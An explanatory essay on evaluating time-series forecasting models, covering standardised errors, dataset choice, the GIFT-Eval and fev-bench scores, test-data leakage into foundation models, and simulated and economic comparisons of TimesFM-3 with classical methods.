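The older and still common practice is to compare forecasting networks on a few datasets. *iTFKAN* (2025) lists the usual eight: four sets of electricity-transformer readings, known as ETT, and one dataset each for electricity use, traffic, weather and exchange rates. Researchers forecast the next 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps and average the MSE and MAE over many starting dates, as *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) describes.

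They usually standardise each series first, by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation, s. This divides every error by s, so

standardised MSE = MSE / s²

On the new scale, a forecast of the training mean is a forecast of 0. Its MSE is 1 if the test data have the same mean and variance as the training data. In that case, a model with an MSE of 0.4 has an MSE 60 per cent lower than this forecast.

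This comparison is a poor guide when a series drifts. Suppose an exchange rate follows a random walk whose daily steps have a variance of 1, with 5,000 days of training data. Over n days, the variance of a random walk around its own mean averages about n/6, so s² is about 833. The no-change forecast has an MSE of h at a horizon of h days. The training mean is much worse, because by the last training day the average squared distance from it is already about n/3. For forecasts made on that day, the standardised MSEs are roughly:

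| Horizons averaged | No change | Training mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1–96 days | 0.06 | 2.06 |
| 1–720 days | 0.43 | 2.43 |

A network with a standardised MSE of 0.10 over 96 days does worse than a no-change forecast, although its score looks excellent. Its relative MSE against no change is about 1.7 and its U2 is about 1.3, far worse than the average of 1.04 for economists' exchange-rate models. Standardising removes the units, as the RMSSE does, but it divides the squared error by the variance of the series' level instead of its average squared change.

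### Choosing the datasets

Differences between models on these datasets are often small. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) gives these standardised MSEs for one of the transformer datasets, ETTm1:

| Steps ahead | DLinear | PatchTST | TimesNet | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.343 | 0.333 | 0.328 | 0.344 |
| 192 | 0.387 | 0.372 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
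| 336 | 0.416 | 0.404 | 0.426 | 0.428 |
| 720 | 0.493 | 0.462 | 0.532 | 0.504 |

TimesNet is the most accurate of the four at 96 steps and the least accurate at 192 and 720. DLinear, a simple linear model, beats iTransformer at three of the four horizons. On ETTm1 and its hourly counterpart ETTh1, PatchTST ranks first in six of eight comparisons and second in the other two. But iTransformer has the best average rank by MSE across the study's wider set of datasets, so reporting only these two datasets would have changed which model came first.

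*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that 46 per cent of the models tested could each appear to be the best available on four datasets chosen to suit that model. The choice of datasets affected the rankings of neural networks more than those of classical methods.

The amount of history each model receives also matters. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) points out that most comparisons on these datasets supply only the last 96 observations, and counts this among the shortcomings that make the comparisons unfair. Ninety-six hourly readings cover four days, so a model that could use a weekly cycle well never receives a complete one.

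In *Position*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should shift effort from increasingly complex networks to rigorous, standardised evaluation. The published version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), recommends statistical tests and reproducible tuning of each model's settings.

### Dividing by a seasonal naive forecast

Newer benchmarks use more varied data and a different yardstick. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-Eval*, assembled 23 datasets with 144,000 series, which yield 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. They divide each model's score by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same month last year. By one of their scores, the CRPS, three models had these results relative to seasonal naive:

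| Horizon | PatchTST | Chronos, large | Moirai, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Long | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Chronos and Moirai are foundation models, while PatchTST was trained separately on each dataset. The foundation models were better at short horizons and PatchTST at longer ones, so which model scores best overall depends on how many tasks of each length the benchmark includes. As with U2, a ratio that falls as the horizon grows doesn't mean PatchTST's forecasts get more accurate. The longer tasks also use fewer datasets.

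Seasonal naive is also harder to beat in some fields than in others. In the same benchmark, the no-change forecast's CRPS was 6 per cent lower than seasonal naive's for sales but more than twice as high for transport. A ratio of 0.9 is therefore more impressive for transport than for sales, where the no-change forecast already has a ratio of 0.94.

### How fev-bench computes a score

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, take the calculation further, with 100 tasks from 96 datasets. For point forecasts, they compute a skill score as follows:

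1. Divide each absolute error by the average seasonal change in that series' training data, which gives a seasonal version of the MASE.
2. Average over the series, the steps ahead and up to 20 starting dates.
3. Divide by the seasonal naive forecast's average on the same task. Call this ratio r, and limit it to between 0.01 and 100.
4. Take the geometric mean of r over all R tasks and subtract it from 1:

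skill = 1 − (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_R)^(1/R)

The first step makes it possible to average errors from series measured in different units. The third adjusts for differences in difficulty between tasks. If a task has only one series, the third step also cancels the training-data denominator, leaving the ratio of two MAEs over the same test period. Because the mean is geometric, replacing seasonal naive with another baseline forecast would not change the ranking unless a ratio reached one of the limits.

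Chronos-2, which leads the published results, has a skill score of 35.5 per cent, so its error is typically about 0.65 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. This ratio uses absolute errors, so it isn't comparable with a U2 or a relative MSE, and it favours forecasts of the median.

Shchur and colleagues also report a win rate, the chance that a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. The two scores can disagree:

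| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 77.0% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| FlowState | 70.5% | 27.8% |
| Toto-1.0 | 66.6% | 28.2% |
| TabPFN-TS | 63.9% | 29.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 20.0% | 0.0% |

TabPFN-TS ranks sixth by win rate but fourth by skill, which takes into account the size of its wins and losses.

A model's win rate also depends on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B on the first two of three tasks and loses to B on the third. Two more models are then added. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A now wins six of its nine comparisons and B wins seven, so B overtakes A although neither model's forecasts have changed. Adding models doesn't change how a skill score ranks A and B.

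Part of Chronos-2's lead comes from using related series, such as prices or planned promotions, which most foundation models do not use. These series are available in 42 of the tasks. On those tasks, Chronos-2 scored 47.0 per cent with the related series and 40.9 per cent without them, measured by a probabilistic version of the skill score.

### Uncertainty intervals and the current leaders

To see how much a ranking depends on the choice of tasks, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculate the scores. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. In their probabilistic comparison, Chronos-2's lead was larger than this variation, but TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 could easily have ranked in the opposite order. If the tasks are independent, the win rate between two equally good models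 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a model has to win roughly 60 of the 100 tasks before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The intervals are calculated as if the tasks were a random sample of forecasting problems, but the developers chose the tasks from public data. Patrick Thompson raised the same objection to the M-competition. Energy, retail and cloud computing supply 66 of the 96 datasets, although the ranking barely changed when Shchur and colleagues gave every field equal weight. Unlike GIFT-Eval, they also avoid reusing a dataset at several horizons, because such tasks are correlated and add little new evidence.

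The leading models change quickly. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that its model ranked sixth of 29 methods on fev-bench, behind TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. TabPFN-3.5 is a general model for tabular data, with no special training on time series. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports the best overall win rates for its model, iAmTime, but describes its performance as comparable to that of Chronos-2 and one version of Toto 2.0.

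### Test data already seen in training

None of these calculations corrects for a model having been trained on the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through the published descriptions of 22 models. Only 6 per cent had never been part of any model's training data. Lag-Llama, for example, was trained on Australian electricity demand, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it as unseen data. Such overlaps are hard to find because people rename, rescale and resample datasets when they republish them.

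Meyer and colleagues report an experiment in which Aksu and colleagues compared two versions of Moirai, one of which had 0.1 per cent of the test data in its training data. That version's mean absolute percentage error was lower by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long ones, and the largest models gained most. These figures are uncertain because the two versions also differed in the rest of their training data. The results table also lists the same six pairs of scores under two different datasets, so some entries are probably wrong.

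In another case, the creators of a benchmark unknowingly included three datasets that some of the models had trained on. Meyer and colleagues reported that those models had "47% - 184% lower" MSE, but an MSE cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. If the percentages are relative to those models' own MSEs, the reductions were about 32 to 65 per cent. On the clean datasets, the best foundation model led by only 0.3 to 14 per cent.

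A model can also gain from training on series that merely resemble the test series and cover the same dates. Meyer and colleagues trained a small network on seven stock indices and some unrelated series, then used it to forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. The MAE up to 1 May was 217 points when the training data for the seven indices ended in December 2019, and 190 when they ran through 2020, although the network was not trained on the S&P 500 in either case. After 1 May, the two versions were equally accurate. The experiment covers only one crash, but the advantage came from data that a forecaster in 2019 could not have had.

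Meyer and colleagues conclude that test data should be new and come from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. Shchur and colleagues reply that waiting months for outcomes is impractical for people developing models. They ask developers to declare any overlap between training and test data, and they replace the affected scores with those of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. They replaced scores on 28 of the 100 tasks for Moirai-2.0 and on 10 for TimesFM-2.5. This removes the incentive to train on test data, but it relies on developers knowing and reporting what they used. Shchur and colleagues also allow training on the same data at a different frequency, such as daily instead of hourly, which Meyer and colleagues regard as leakage.

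### TimesFM-3 on simulated series

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, avoided the problem by generating new series. They used nine known processes, including ones with seasonal patterns, a sudden break, growth that levels off and demand that is usually zero. For each process they simulated 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, 7,200 in all. They compared forecasts of the next 12 steps from Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, with those from classical methods.

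TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length. Automatic ARIMA, which chooses its own equation for each series, had the lowest in 10. Dividing each method's MASE by the lowest in the same combination gives:

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst, without the two shortest seasonal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
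| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 was never far behind the best method. The automatic classical methods sometimes failed badly, mainly when they had only two years of monthly data. With so little data, they almost never fitted a seasonal pattern, even when there was one. With at least four years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA's error was 21 to 24 per cent lower than TimesFM-3's.

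The worst ratios depend on which methods are in the comparison. In a version with varied parameters, Ebrahim and colleagues ran the classical methods without specifying that the data were monthly. Automatic ARIMA's worst ratio improved to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, but its forecasts in the worst case were no better. The ratio improved because seasonal naive, which had been very accurate there, did worse without the monthly setting, so the best score in the comparison was worse.

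For demand that is usually zero, the choice of measure decided the result:

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its percentiles | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 |
| Average of past demand | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 |

TimesFM-3's standard output is the median, which had a lower MASE than ARIMA and the other classical methods but did no better on that measure than forecasting zero. Averaging its percentiles approximates the mean and lowers the RMSSE, but only to about the same level as forecasting the average of past demand. A benchmark that used only the MASE would rank TimesFM-3 above the classical methods for forecasts that would leave a shop persistently short of stock.

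TimesFM-3's advantage also disappeared at longer horizons. Over steps 25 to 48, its worst ratio was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for automatic ARIMA, even excluding the process that levels off. On that process, with 200 past observations, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 while the true series stayed near 200.

The simulation shows how TimesFM-3 behaves on these nine processes, but real series are more varied. Its developers trained it partly on synthetic data, which may have included similar processes, although not these series. On 1,000 real monthly series from the 2018 M4 competition, it matched the entries ranked fifth to seventh and did worse than the best four. Nobody can rule out that its training data included those series.

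### Economic forecasts after the training date

Ebrahim and colleagues also tested the models on 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the end of TimesFM-3's documented training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.54, against 0.61 for TimesFM-3, but the difference was not statistically significant. TimesFM-3 extended recent movements too far in a few series, such as short-term interest rates after the 2024 cuts, which raised its average. The test covers a single 18-month period, so it is weak evidence against a model that does well on a broad benchmark. But it shows that a high rank on such a benchmark doesn't guarantee an advantage on economic data, which account for only 10 of the 96 datasets in fev-bench.

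Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, reached the more favourable conclusion that foundation models could match or beat classical ones. They used Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai to forecast the growth of New Zealand's GDP and three of its sectors, with data from 1999 to 2024. The comparison models included a no-change forecast, ARIMA and two models from the country's central bank. All the models did worse during sudden shocks, but the foundation models recovered faster. However, the foundation models' training data may have included other countries' series from the pandemic, which is the indirect overlap that Meyer and colleagues describe.

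### Predictability at each horizon

A low error can come from a good model or an easy series. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, tries to measure how predictable a series is before anyone fits a model. Auto mutual information (AMI) is the amount by which knowing today's value reduces uncertainty about the value h periods later. It is zero if the two are independent. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

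AMI = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

so e^(−2 × AMI) equals 1 − ρ². This is the lowest MSE that a forecast from today's value can achieve, relative to forecasting the long-run mean.

Catt calculated the AMI for 47,992 monthly series from the M4 competition. The median AMI fell by 51 to 61 per cent between one and 18 months ahead, depending on the type of data. At each horizon, Catt compared the most predictable tenth of the series with the least predictable tenth. The most predictable tenth had a median MASE that was 29 per cent lower for exponential smoothing and 37 per cent lower for N-BEATS, a neural network. For individual series, the link between AMI and MASE was weak, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.13.

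The median MASE of the seasonal naive forecast rose from 0.84 in the least predictable tenth of series to 1.24 in the most predictable. Catt attributes this to the denominator, which is very small for series with a regular seasonal pattern, so even small errors give a high MASE. Dividing by the seasonal naive forecast's test error, as fev-bench does, largely avoids this problem.

Even when AMI is high, a sophisticated model may do little better than a simple one. At one month, the typical correlation in Catt's data is about 0.96, which makes the lowest achievable MSE only 8 per cent of the variance. But the same correlation also makes the no-change forecast accurate. The formula from the earlier example, (1 + ρ)/2, gives a relative MSE of 0.98, so the best forecast from today's value would have an MSE only 2 per cent lower than that of the no-change forecast.
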